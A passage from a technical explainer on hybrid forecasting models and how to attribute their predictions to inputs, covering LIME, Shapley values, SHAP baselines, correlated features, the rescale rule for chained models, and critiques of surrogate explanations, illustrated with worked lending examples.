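| Arizona electricity demand | Mean absolute percentage error | 4.03% | not tested | 2.09% |

The low-cost carrier is the clearest case of harm. Contini and colleagues report that the LSTM could not extract any meaningful pattern from the first model's residuals, and adding its output raised the error by 75%. The flag carrier's residuals also seemed to be mostly noise, but the harm was slight. *One Step Closer to Ground Truth* (2026) deliberately produced the same kind of failure by replacing the residuals with random noise of the same variance. The corrections learned from that noise increased the first model's error.

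Modelling the residuals may not improve a forecast even when they contain a pattern. Lian and colleagues forecast volatility, a measure of how much prices fluctuate, from hourly data. Their first model was a simple regression on the latest value and two recent averages. Its residuals had about 82% less variance than the original series, but they still had a correlation of −0.35 with their own values six steps earlier. Adding an LSTM trained on these residuals nevertheless made the forecasts worse for all five assets. An LSTM trained on the original series did best, possibly because the regression had removed persistence that a network could have learned from. The researchers chose the settings of both neural models by their error over the test period itself. This makes the LSTM's result look better than it should, but it strengthens the evidence against the hybrid, which had the same advantage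 and still did worse than the regression alone.

The largest improvement in the table is Maneshni's, where adding a support vector machine to ARIMA cut the error roughly in half. A support vector machine fits a flexible curve and ignores errors within a set tolerance. This one also received the day of the week as an input, which ARIMA did not, and Maneshni did not test it alone, so the gain may come from the extra information and not from the combination. The test also covered only seven days, and an LSTM alone had a lower error over those days (1.74%) than the combination did.

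The temperature hybrid has a smaller advantage, which almost disappears on root mean squared error (3.33 °C against 3.34 °C for SARIMA), a measure that gives large errors more weight. It is also hard to see how the LSTM could have produced this advantage. If the shrinking factor compounds, the corrections over all 293 days are equivalent to only about 16 days of corrections at full strength. To lower the mean error by 0.24 °C, they would have had to average more than 4 °C before shrinking and nearly always be in the right direction. Rajeev and colleagues credit the LSTM with catching warm spells in late autumn, but by then the same factor would have reduced its corrections to almost nothing.

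Over the 90 test days, SARIMAX on its own predicted total fuel demand at Copenhagen more accurately than the hybrid, which was more accurate than the LSTM. SARIMAX, the one model the distributor's planners could interpret, had an average percentage error of 6.35%, compared with 17.5% for the expertise-based method the distributor had been using.

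## Attributing one prediction to its inputs

Lenders, unlike the fuel planners at Copenhagen, often find that their most accurate model is a black box, so they need a post hoc explanation of each prediction. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, give each input a signed share of one prediction, called a feature attribution.

### The problem of dividing a prediction

Each feature's share of a prediction is easy to find in a linear model, because the feature affects the score in the same way regardless of the other features' values. In a black-box model, its effect can depend on those values.

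Take a model g with two inputs, high debt and a missed payment, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its predicted risks of default are:

- g(0,0) = 0.10 for an applicant with neither
- g(1,0) = 0.20 for high debt only
- g(0,1) = 0.30 for a missed payment only
- g(1,1) = 0.60 for both

An applicant with both problems has a predicted risk 0.50 higher than an applicant with neither. Removing only the debt lowers the prediction by 0.30, and removing only the missed payment lowers it by 0.40. These effects add up to 0.70, more than the 0.50 difference, because each problem increases the effect of the other. Debt adds 0.10 to a clean record but 0.30 to a record with a missed payment. An attribution method has to divide that extra 0.20 between the two problems.

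### LIME: a simple model of the area around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box, but the imitation only has to be good near the case being explained. LIME works in four steps:

1. Describe the case as a set of components that can be on or off, such as the words in a message or the patches of an image.
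2. Switch off random components to create many variants of the case, and run the black box on each.
3. Give each variant a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original case.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few non-zero weights to the black box's outputs. Those weights are the explanation.

Formally, for a black box f and a case x, LIME looks for the surrogate h that minimises

L(f, h, πₓ) + Ω(h), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − h(z′))².

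Here z is a variant and z′ is the list of its components that are on. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the variant and the case grows, at a rate set by the width σ. Ω penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights, which limits the explanation to K components. In practice they choose the components with Lasso, then fit their weights by least squares.

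For the applicant with both problems, LIME switches a component off by setting it to 0, so there are only four variants, including the original. The table gives the surrogate's weights if LIME samples all four equally often and D is straight-line distance.

| Weight on a variant with one change | Debt | Missed payment | Surrogate's prediction for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (distance ignored) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
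| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The explanation therefore depends on σ, even for a model this small. When σ is very small, the shares approach 0.30 and 0.40, the effects of removing each problem alone. When σ is very large, the shares add up to 0.50, but the surrogate then predicts 0.55 for an applicant to whom g gives 0.60. With more features, LIME can only sample the variants, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling adds random error.

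Even a rough explanation can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages had the same pattern, so testing accuracy on them could not expose the fault.

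LIME also needs little computing time on tables and text. Explaining a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, with 5,000 variants, took under three seconds on a laptop. But Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the variants and showing it to the user.

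### Shapley values: averaging over every order

SHAP uses a method from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. How much an employee adds to the profit may depend on which colleagues are present. Lloyd Shapley's solution, published in 1953, is to imagine the employees arriving one at a time, record how much the profit rises when each arrives, and average each employee's amounts over every possible order of arrival.

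In an explanation, the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are present. With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

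For g, "absent" can mean set to 0, which makes the applicant with neither problem the baseline. There are only two orders.

| Order | Added by debt | Added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Missed payment first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The shares add up to 0.50, and each feature gets half of the extra 0.20. Neither share measures how much g's prediction would change if that feature changed. If this applicant cleared the debt, the prediction would fall by 0.30, although the debt's share is 0.20.

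The case for this particular average rests on four properties, usually called axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

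Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all four properties (*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, 2020). In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derived the same formula for explanations from a slightly different list of conditions. The most distinctive one, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features. They concluded that methods that assign features numbers other than their Shapley values, including LIME with its usual weights, violate consistency or produce numbers that do not add up to the prediction.

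This proof shows how to divide v once someone has defined it. But a predictive model normally needs a value for every input, so it has no output for "debt present, everything else absent". To define v, someone has to choose what replaces the absent features, and the axioms do not determine that choice.

### How SHAP estimates the values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's framework for applying Shapley values to models. The main practical obstacle is the number of feature combinations. Each of the 23 features in the FICO data can be present or absent, which gives about 8.4 million combinations, and each combination may require many runs of the model.

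KernelSHAP, which works on any model, uses the same kind of regression as LIME but replaces LIME's distance weights with

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where s is the number of features present and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, so the surrogate must match the black box exactly in those two cases. For g, this fixes the starting point at 0.10 and makes the shares add up to 0.50. The two remaining variants have equal weights. A linear surrogate that fitted them exactly would give debt 0.10 and the missed payment 0.20, which is 0.20 short of the total. Least squares splits the shortfall evenly and arrives at 0.20 and 0.30, the Shapley values.

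With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of combinations, so two runs can give slightly different explanations. Another approach adds the features one at a time in random orders. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe a sampling refinement, developed by two of them, that matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the combinations.

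For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP can avoid sampling combinations. It calculates the exact shares for each tree from its leaves and, by linearity, adds them up across the trees. Given a set of baseline cases, it can exactly divide the prediction of even Wang and Lin's 800 trees.

Forecasting models can be much slower to explain because they may take hundreds of past values as inputs. In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) used a Transformer, a type of neural network, to forecast a week of hourly electricity demand. SHAP's Permutation Explainer, which samples orderings of the inputs, took about eight minutes to explain one forecast. When they treated each past day's demand and each outside variable as a single feature, the time fell to 3.5 seconds, but the explanation no longer showed which hours mattered.

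### The baseline sets the question

An attribution explains the difference between a prediction and a baseline, so it changes when the baseline changes. The table gives the Shapley values for the same applicant and model g against four baselines. In the mixed population, 60% of applicants have neither problem, 20% have only high debt, 10% have only a missed payment and 10% have both.

| Baseline | Baseline prediction | Difference to explain | Debt | Missed payment |
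|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High debt only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Missed payment only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mixed population | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

All four rows are correct. Debt gets zero in the second row because the applicant and the baseline both have high debt, so it can't explain why their predictions differ. The last row averages the attributions obtained using each member of the population as the baseline.

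A carelessly chosen baseline can make an explanation depend on how the data are encoded. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts a lower value for men, with zero as the baseline for every feature. If the data record men as 0, being male gets a share of zero. If the data record men as 1, being male gets −10, although the models for the two encodings make identical predictions.

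Using a population as the baseline instead of a single case avoids that problem, but the analyst must still decide whom to include. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained a neural network to predict death within fifteen years from NHANES I, an American health survey, and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with everyone in the survey, his age and sex had large effects, because the survey included many younger people and women. When he was compared only with other older men, his sex had no effect and his age had a smaller one, while his physical activity counted for much more because he was active for a man of his age.

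The researchers recommend grouping people by features that matter to the question but that people cannot change, such as age and sex, and using the relevant group as the baseline. In their tests, attributions that used such a baseline were better at identifying which features moved the predictions for older men. But the tests replaced each feature with the older men's average, which favoured a baseline of older men. The results confirm that the attributions work for comparisons within a group, but not that this is the right comparison to make.

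A lender also has to choose a baseline. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her probably wants a comparison with people it approved. If the baseline is a random sample of all past applicants, many of whom the bank also refused, the software may attribute only a small share of the prediction to a serious problem that is common among applicants.

### When features are correlated

A population baseline does not specify how to fill in absent features when the features are related to each other. Suppose an applicant has six late payments, and the method needs a prediction with the late payments present and the external risk estimate absent.

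Marginal sampling takes the risk estimate from random past applicants. Some of the resulting files will pair six late payments with an excellent risk estimate, a combination that may never occur in reality. Conditional sampling takes the estimate only from past applicants whose payment records resemble this applicant's.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling. Because this is difficult to compute, they approximated it by assuming the features were independent, which amounts to marginal sampling. Jullum and colleagues report that almost all available software still computes marginal values.

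Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was better than the definition. They consider a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain.

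Marginal sampling gives the whole 0.5 to x₁. Under conditional sampling, knowing that x₂ is 1 means x₁ must be 1 too, so the expected prediction rises from 0.5 to 1 whichever input comes first. Each input then gets 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. The null-player axiom still holds, because it applies to v, and x₂ changes v under conditional sampling. But most readers would take the axiom to mean that an input the model never uses gets zero, which is not the case here.

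Janzing and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs, regardless of how the features are related in the world. Jullum and colleagues reply that marginal sampling runs the model on implausible combinations of features unlike anything in its training data, and that its outputs there have little practical relevance. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives "teenage grandmothers" as an example. Such cases may not matter to someone who only wants to reconstruct the model's decision boundary, but they can mislead someone who wants to know how the system performs on real people.

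Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested two purposes. For the first, they fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the features to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly certain in advance because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to the average.

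In their second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking, because Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, while conditional sampling spreads the credit across the group. A different penalty, which spreads the model's weight across correlated genes, achieved a similar spread of credit with marginal values. A scientist can therefore often fix this problem by changing the model instead of the explanation.

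Conditional values may also help an auditor detect that a lender's model indirectly relies on a characteristic it is not supposed to use. In another test, the same researchers trained a mortality model without body mass index. The conditional values still attributed part of its predictions to the index, because it was correlated with waist circumference and other features that the model did use. The researchers note that simply measuring the correlations might work as well.

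For a loan officer who wants to know what the model computed, marginal values are the better default because they are always zero for features the model doesn't use. They are also easier to estimate, because conditional sampling needs past cases that match the applicant, and there may be no exact match on several detailed features. *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values* (Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas, 2020) uses decision trees to group similar cases and applies the method to the FICO data. The trees are a second fitted model, and any error in them carries over into the explanation.

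*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of sampling a source of controversy. An attribution chart should therefore state its baseline and the kind of sampling that produced it. Tests of faithfulness address the separate question of whether the shares match the model in practice.

### Permutation importance measures something else

Many papers also report permutation importance. To measure the importance of debt, an analyst shuffles the debt figures so that each applicant gets someone else's, then records how much less accurate the model becomes. This gives one number per feature for the whole dataset and requires the true outcomes. Ordinary SHAP values explain one prediction at a time and don't require the true outcomes.

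The two methods can give different results without either being wrong. Suppose the effect of debt in g is a chance pattern in the training data and debt is unrelated to default among new applicants. SHAP still gives debt 0.20 for the applicant with both problems, because g does use it. Shuffling the debts of new applicants would not reduce accuracy on average, so the permutation importance of debt would be about zero. The officer can learn from the SHAP value how the model used debt, and the developer can learn from the permutation importance that using it does not make the model more accurate.

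Shapley values can also show how each input affects accuracy if v measures the model's error instead of its prediction. Chen, Lundberg and Lee tried this on a second mortality model, simulating a data-entry fault by recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms in two of the survey's later rounds. Each input's share of the prediction looked much as it had in the training data, so the fault would have been easy to miss. The shares of the error revealed it, but only among people who had died. The model associated higher weight with lower risk, so the inflated figures made its predictions worse for those who died and better for those who survived.

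It is often unclear which kind of importance a report presents. In *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 77 studies with 98 models that predict or detect infections after surgery. Of the 62 black-box models, 27 were explained with SHAP and seven with permutation importance, while 15 had no named method. The reviewers found that many studies reported "feature importance" without making clear which question their method answered, but they give no count. If such a study ranks the length of the operation first, a surgeon cannot tell whether it strongly affected the patients' predicted risks or whether the model would be less accurate without it.

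## Explaining several models joined together

Readers of a hybrid's attribution chart also need to know which models the chart covers. An analyst who can run the entire hybrid can treat it as one black box and estimate its Shapley values with KernelSHAP, so that the shares reflect every model. This can be slow, because each of the thousands of runs goes through all the models. It also doesn't show which model produced a share, and it is impossible if another company owns one of the models and keeps it secret.

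The alternative is to explain each model separately and combine the results. Nolle and colleagues call the component that would do this an "Explanation Mixer", but they leave its workings to each application and describe a general method for hybrids as an open research question. For Shapley values, how to combine the explanations correctly depends on whether the hybrid adds its models' outputs, chooses between the models or feeds one model's output into the next.

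### Additive hybrids

The linearity axiom implies that a feature's share in an additive hybrid is the sum of its shares in the components, provided both explanations use the same baseline and the same kind of sampling. Suppose a lender adds a small linear model, 0.05 × debt + 0.02 × missed payment, to the black box g. The table shows the shares for an applicant with debt and a missed payment, compared with an applicant who has neither.

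| Model | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| g | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Hybrid | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

A report on the readable linear model alone would rank debt above the missed payment, which is the wrong order for the hybrid.

Adding the shares also removes an ambiguity that arises when a modeller trains both parts together. In the earlier discount example, the linear part's weight could be 20, 0 or −30. Its share for a 10-point discount, compared with no discount, would then be 200, 0 or −300 units. The hybrid's share is 200 units in all three cases because the hybrid computes the same function each time. A planner can therefore rely on the total even when the split between the parts is arbitrary.

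Credit models often add their components as log-odds, then convert the sum into a probability, as logistic regression does. The components' contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability, because the conversion is not linear. Chen and colleagues found that one model's most important features ranked differently on the two scales.

Forecasts with a residual correction need more care to explain, because the network's inputs come from the first model. Suppose a statistical model forecasts next week's sales as a constant plus 0.5 × last week's sales, and a network adds 0.4 × last week's residual. If last week's sales had been 10 units higher, the residual would also have been 10 units higher, and the forecast would have risen by 5 + 4 = 9 units. A chart of the statistical model alone would show only 5 of those units, and a chart of the network alone would label the other 4 as the effect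 of "last week's residual", which means little to a stock manager. To capture the full effect, the analyst has to recalculate the residuals every time the explanation method changes a past sales figure.

### Gated hybrids

Suppose the lender instead predicts a risk of 0.10 for every applicant without a missed payment and uses g only for the rest. The applicant with both problems still gets 0.60 and the applicant with neither still gets 0.10, but high debt alone no longer raises the prediction.

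| Order | Added by debt | Added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Missed payment first | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The missed payment also affected this applicant's prediction through the gate, by sending the applicant to g, the model in which debt counts. An analyst might leave out this effect by explaining only g, since g produced the prediction, and report 0.20 and 0.30. That explanation and the one that includes the gate both add up to 0.50, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

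A badly chosen baseline can completely hide the gate's effect. An analyst explaining g might draw the baseline from the applicants g has scored, all of whom have a missed payment. The missed payment then gets a share of zero, even though this applicant's predicted risk would have been 0.10 without it.

Developers may also want to know how much each component contributes to a gated system. How often the gate uses a component can be a poor guide to this. A gate could send most cases to one component even though the system would lose almost nothing without it, because another component would have handled them equally well. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) separates use from contribution, using 18 models and 880 programming problems. The routing record shows which models the system tends to choose, while a model's Shapley value measures how much it adds, on average,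 to what a group of the models can solve.

### Serial hybrids and the rescale rule

In a serial hybrid, someone has to translate the last model's shares into shares for the original features. Chen and colleagues propose a method for this, the generalised rescale rule, in the paper that also contains the mortality models discussed earlier. It extends DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through the layers of a neural network, to chains that mix networks, trees and linear models. With two models and a single baseline case, it has four steps:

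1. Run the applicant and the baseline case through the chain and record the intermediate values.
2. Divide the difference between their final predictions among the last model's inputs, using a method that suits that model, such as TreeSHAP for trees.
3. Divide each intermediate value's share by the difference in that value between the two cases. The result is a credit per unit.
4. Divide the difference in each intermediate value among the original features, and multiply those shares by the credit per unit.

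For example, suppose an applicant's credit score is 100 points below the baseline case's, and the bank's model adds 0.20 to the predicted risk because of this difference. Each point then accounts for 0.002 of the added risk. If a missed payment accounts for 60 of the points and debt for 40, the missed payment contributes 0.12 to the added risk and the debt contributes 0.08. If the baseline is a population, the analyst repeats the calculation for each member and averages the results.

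The shares add up to the full difference in prediction at every stage. Once the analyst fixes the baseline cases, the rule also gives the same result every time, unlike KernelSHAP.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that every point of an intermediate score matters equally. That is true if all the models are linear, and Chen and colleagues prove that the rule then gives exact Shapley values, except when an intermediate value is the same for the applicant and the baseline case. In that case, the rule gives the value no credit to pass back, even if two features moved it in opposite directions. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, a shorter version of the work, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) call passing the credit back in proportion "clearly an approximation" when the models are non-linear.

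Suppose the first model calculates s = 2 × debt + missed payment, and the second refuses anyone with s of at least 2. An applicant with both problems has s = 3, and the baseline applicant, with neither, has s = 0. The rule divides credit for the refusal in proportion to what each input adds to s, so debt gets 2/3 and the missed payment gets 1/3. But high debt is enough for a refusal by itself, and a missed payment never changes the decision, with or without high debt. The exact Shapley values are therefore 1 for debt and 0 for the missed payment.

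A one-line model that refuses everyone with high debt would make the same decisions, and the rule would correctly give 1 and 0 for that model. The explanation therefore depends on how the developers arranged the calculation as well as on the resulting decisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not guarantee "implementation invariance", the property that models with identical outputs get identical explanations.

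The error can be far larger when features nearly cancel in the first model. Let s = 2 × debt − 1.9 × savings, with a refusal when s is at least 0.1. An applicant with high debt and some savings has s = 0.1, so the rule divides the whole refusal by a difference of 0.1, which gives a credit of 10 per unit of s. Debt gets 20 and savings get −19. These add up to 1, as they should, but the exact values are again 1 for debt and 0 for savings. Averaging over many baseline cases reduces the effect of such extreme figures, though a few of them could still dominate the average.

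The 2019 paper also discusses a refinement called RevealCancel, for cases where the first model is linear. It puts the features that raise s in one group and those that lower it in another, calculates exact Shapley values for the two groups, and then divides each group's share proportionally among its features. This fixes the savings example, giving 1 and 0. It does not help with the missed payment example, because debt and the missed payment both raise s and are therefore in the same group.

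### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on three chains. Their main test, called ablation, substitutes average values for the features with the largest shares and measures how much the model's output changes. They compared the rule with LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, another method that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

| Chain | Speed | Ablation result |
|---|---|---|
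| Neural network, then boosted trees, to recognise handwritten zeros | About 10 times faster than the other methods | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, similar to IME |
| Boosted trees, then a loss function, to explain errors in mortality predictions | About 100 times faster | Best or close to best |
| Two scores, then a bank's boosted trees, to predict repayment | About 10 times faster than LIME, and faster still than KernelSHAP and IME | Similar to KernelSHAP and IME, much better than LIME |

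The speed advantage is clear. The ablation results are weaker evidence that the shares are right, because the test depends mainly on the order of the features. In the refusal example, the rule and the exact Shapley values both rank debt first, and replacing the debt reverses the refusal. Both explanations would therefore get the same test result, even though one of them attributes part of the refusal to a missed payment that had no effect.

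The 2019 paper reports a similar test on simulated data with 60 features, in which an LSTM extracted features for boosted trees. The rule did slightly better than KernelSHAP and IME, which the paper attributes partly to sampling noise in those methods. But the simulated target was a linear function of the inputs, which may have favoured the rule, since it is exact for linear chains. In a toy example with four inputs and one non-linear step, an improved version of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than the rescale rule did.

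The loss function in the table is one more model in the chain, and the researchers found the weights recorded in pounds by treating it that way. In the unaltered surveys, the model's errors were much larger in later years than in its training data, and the attributions pointed to blood lead as one cause. To check this, they replaced the blood lead values of the ten people with the largest lead-related errors in each period, which changed the model's errors more in the later data. This supports their reading, but ten people per period is a very small sample.

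### Scores that belong to another company

The simplest shortcut with a serial hybrid is to explain only its last model, but that model's inputs may mean nothing to the person reading the explanation. For example, the inputs might be 50 numbers that a network extracted from the text of a loan application.

Chen and colleagues simulated a common version of this problem with the FICO data. They left out FICO's own external risk estimate because it was opaque, and divided 22 features among three imaginary companies. One company used three features about the age and number of an applicant's accounts to produce a "fraud score", and another used nine features to produce a "credit score". The third, a bank, combined the two scores with the remaining ten features. All three models predicted repayment, so the "fraud score" did not measure fraud.

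An explanation of the bank's model alone ranked the fraud score and the credit score as extremely important. But an applicant who is told that her credit score counted against her still doesn't know what to check or change. When the researchers traced the importance of these scores back to the original features, they found that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last delinquency.

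A low number of months since the last missed payment made applicants look safer, probably because the FICO file uses negative codes for special cases, including −7 for applicants with no delinquency, and a model treats these codes as low numbers. Even an explanation in terms of the original features can therefore mislead someone who does not know how the data encode them, in this case by suggesting that a recent missed payment is a good sign.

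The rescale rule lets the companies produce such an explanation without showing each other their models. The bank explains its own model and sends each company the share attributed to that company's score. The company divides that share among its features and sends the result back. The bank and the companies must all use the same baseline cases, and the bank must send a separate share for each one because the rule handles one baseline case at a time. The companies also have to agree to take part.

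Chen and colleagues suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, and recommend their rule mainly for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. Lending decisions are high-stakes, but they argue that neither alternative is feasible when the models belong to different companies. The applicant then gets either an approximate explanation or none, and an approximate one might lead her to dispute a missed payment that had no effect on the refusal.

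Explaining the last model is useful when its inputs are predictions that a developer wants to compare. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues stacked five neural networks that predicted mortality. When logistic regression combined the predictions, it relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. When boosted trees combined them, a higher risk from one of those two networks lowered the final prediction. This may not have been a fault, since the trees were more accurate overall, but a chart of the original features would not have shown the effect.

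### Explaining a surrogate instead

Another shortcut is to fit a surrogate to a model's outputs and explain the surrogate. Rahimi and Patel (2025), in *AI-Based Demand Forecasting and Load Balancing for Optimising Energy use in Healthcare*, forecast a hospital's hourly electricity use with ARIMA, an LSTM and Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook. They wanted SHAP values for all three, but ARIMA and Prophet do not directly support SHAP, so they fitted random forests to the previous 24 hours of electricity use and explained the forests.

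Their description doesn't make clear what the forests were trained to predict. They say that the forest for ARIMA approximates ARIMA's predictions, but also that they trained it "to predict energy consumption". To serve as a surrogate, the forest has to learn from ARIMA's forecasts. If it learned from actual consumption instead, it is a separate forecasting model, and its SHAP values don't explain ARIMA's forecasts.

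| | ARIMA | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the forecasts | 87.73 | 59.78 |
| Average SHAP value, 1 hour earlier | 153.89 | 153.89 |
| Average SHAP value, 12 hours earlier | 25.46 | 25.46 |
| Average SHAP value, 24 hours earlier | 13.22 | 13.22 |

The SHAP values are identical to two decimal places, although Prophet's error was about a third lower. Two different models are very unlikely to produce that result, so the figures probably describe the same forest or come from a copying error.

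The values are also implausible for either model. Prophet adds a trend to seasonal curves that depend on the date and time, so the previous hour's consumption is not an input to its forecast. With the settings Rahimi and Patel chose, ARIMA has no term for consumption 12 or 24 hours earlier, so that consumption can affect the forecast only indirectly, through past errors. A forest trained on the hospital's actual consumption could easily have learned its daily cycle.

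Rahimi and Patel nevertheless conclude from these values that ARIMA and Prophet rely on too few past observations, and that this helps explain why the LSTM was more accurate. They report no measure of how closely the forests matched the models, so the conclusion has no support. They could have measured this by comparing each forest's output with its model's forecasts on new data. ARIMA did not need a surrogate, since with these settings it has only four main weights, which anyone can read directly.

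Neural forecasting models do not need one either. In *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*, Dai, Bader and Gysi (2026) describe a version of the open-source library Darts that runs SHAP's permutation method directly on neural forecasters, including four large pre-trained models. They decided against Deep SHAP, an earlier relative of the rescale rule, partly because it works only with certain network architectures. In their comparison, only two of the seven libraries that offered pre-trained forecasting models also included tools for explaining the forecasts.

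### Explaining the rest of the pipeline

A bank's loss forecast combines several models, and when the forecast is wrong, the bank wants to know which of them caused the error. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses Shapley values to attribute the error to whole models instead of features. The baseline is the actual loss, and including a model in the calculation means replacing the figure that was later observed with that model's estimate.

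Suppose a bank has lent 1,000,000. One model predicted that 3% of the money would default, and another predicted that the bank would lose 50% of the defaulted amount, which gives a loss of 15,000. In fact 2% defaulted and the bank lost 40% of that, or 8,000, so the prediction was 7,000 too high. Replacing the actual default rate with the predicted one adds 4,000 to the loss if the analyst does it before replacing the other rate, and 5,000 if the analyst does it afterward. The default model's share of the error is the average, 4,500, and the other model's share is the remaining 2,500. The paper's version also includes a model of early repayment. The method requires the actual outcomes, so it can help a bank decide which model to repair but cannot explain a forecast when the bank makes it.

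*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the same averaging to two runs of a bank's forecasting system, such as one used for American stress tests. Analysts often switch the inputs from their old values to their new ones one at a time, so each input's share of the difference depends on the order. Shapley values avoid this. They also treat the system as a whole, so they can be used however many models the inputs pass through.

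A pipeline may continue beyond the prediction to a decision and its costs. In *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) start with SHAP values for a trading model's output, the amount of each share to hold. They then carry these values through the resulting trades, returns and trading costs to the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Like the rescale rule, their method treats each stage as roughly linear, but it uses the slope at the current values instead of the average slope between a case and a baseline.

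In the results for 2006 to 2024, some signals improved returns before costs but led to so much trading that they reduced returns after costs. A chart that covered only the model's output, and not the later stages, could not have shown this. The approximation's correlation with estimated Shapley values for the Sharpe ratio was about 0.90 for a neural network and 0.76 for boosted trees. About 10% of the yearly attributions were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so many individual attributions may be noise.

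Liang and colleagues also used the attributions to adjust the portfolios, giving more influence to signals that had helped in earlier years and less to those that had hurt. The neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83. Most of that gain came from halving the amount of trading, and a simple limit on trades might have achieved some of it without any explanation method. When they averaged the attributions from both models, the boosted trees' ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.76 with little change in trading, which is better evidence that the attributions contained useful information.

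## Hybrids that use readable rules first and a black box for the rest

A lender or hospital that does not use a black box has no need to approximate its reasoning. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that modellers should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She objects that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model, so it may misdescribe how the model reached a prediction. She also disputes the usual reason for choosing a black box, its accuracy. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, note that she has called the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth. They propose measuring the trade-off with hybrids, which can be partly interpretable.

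### Whether readable models are less accurate

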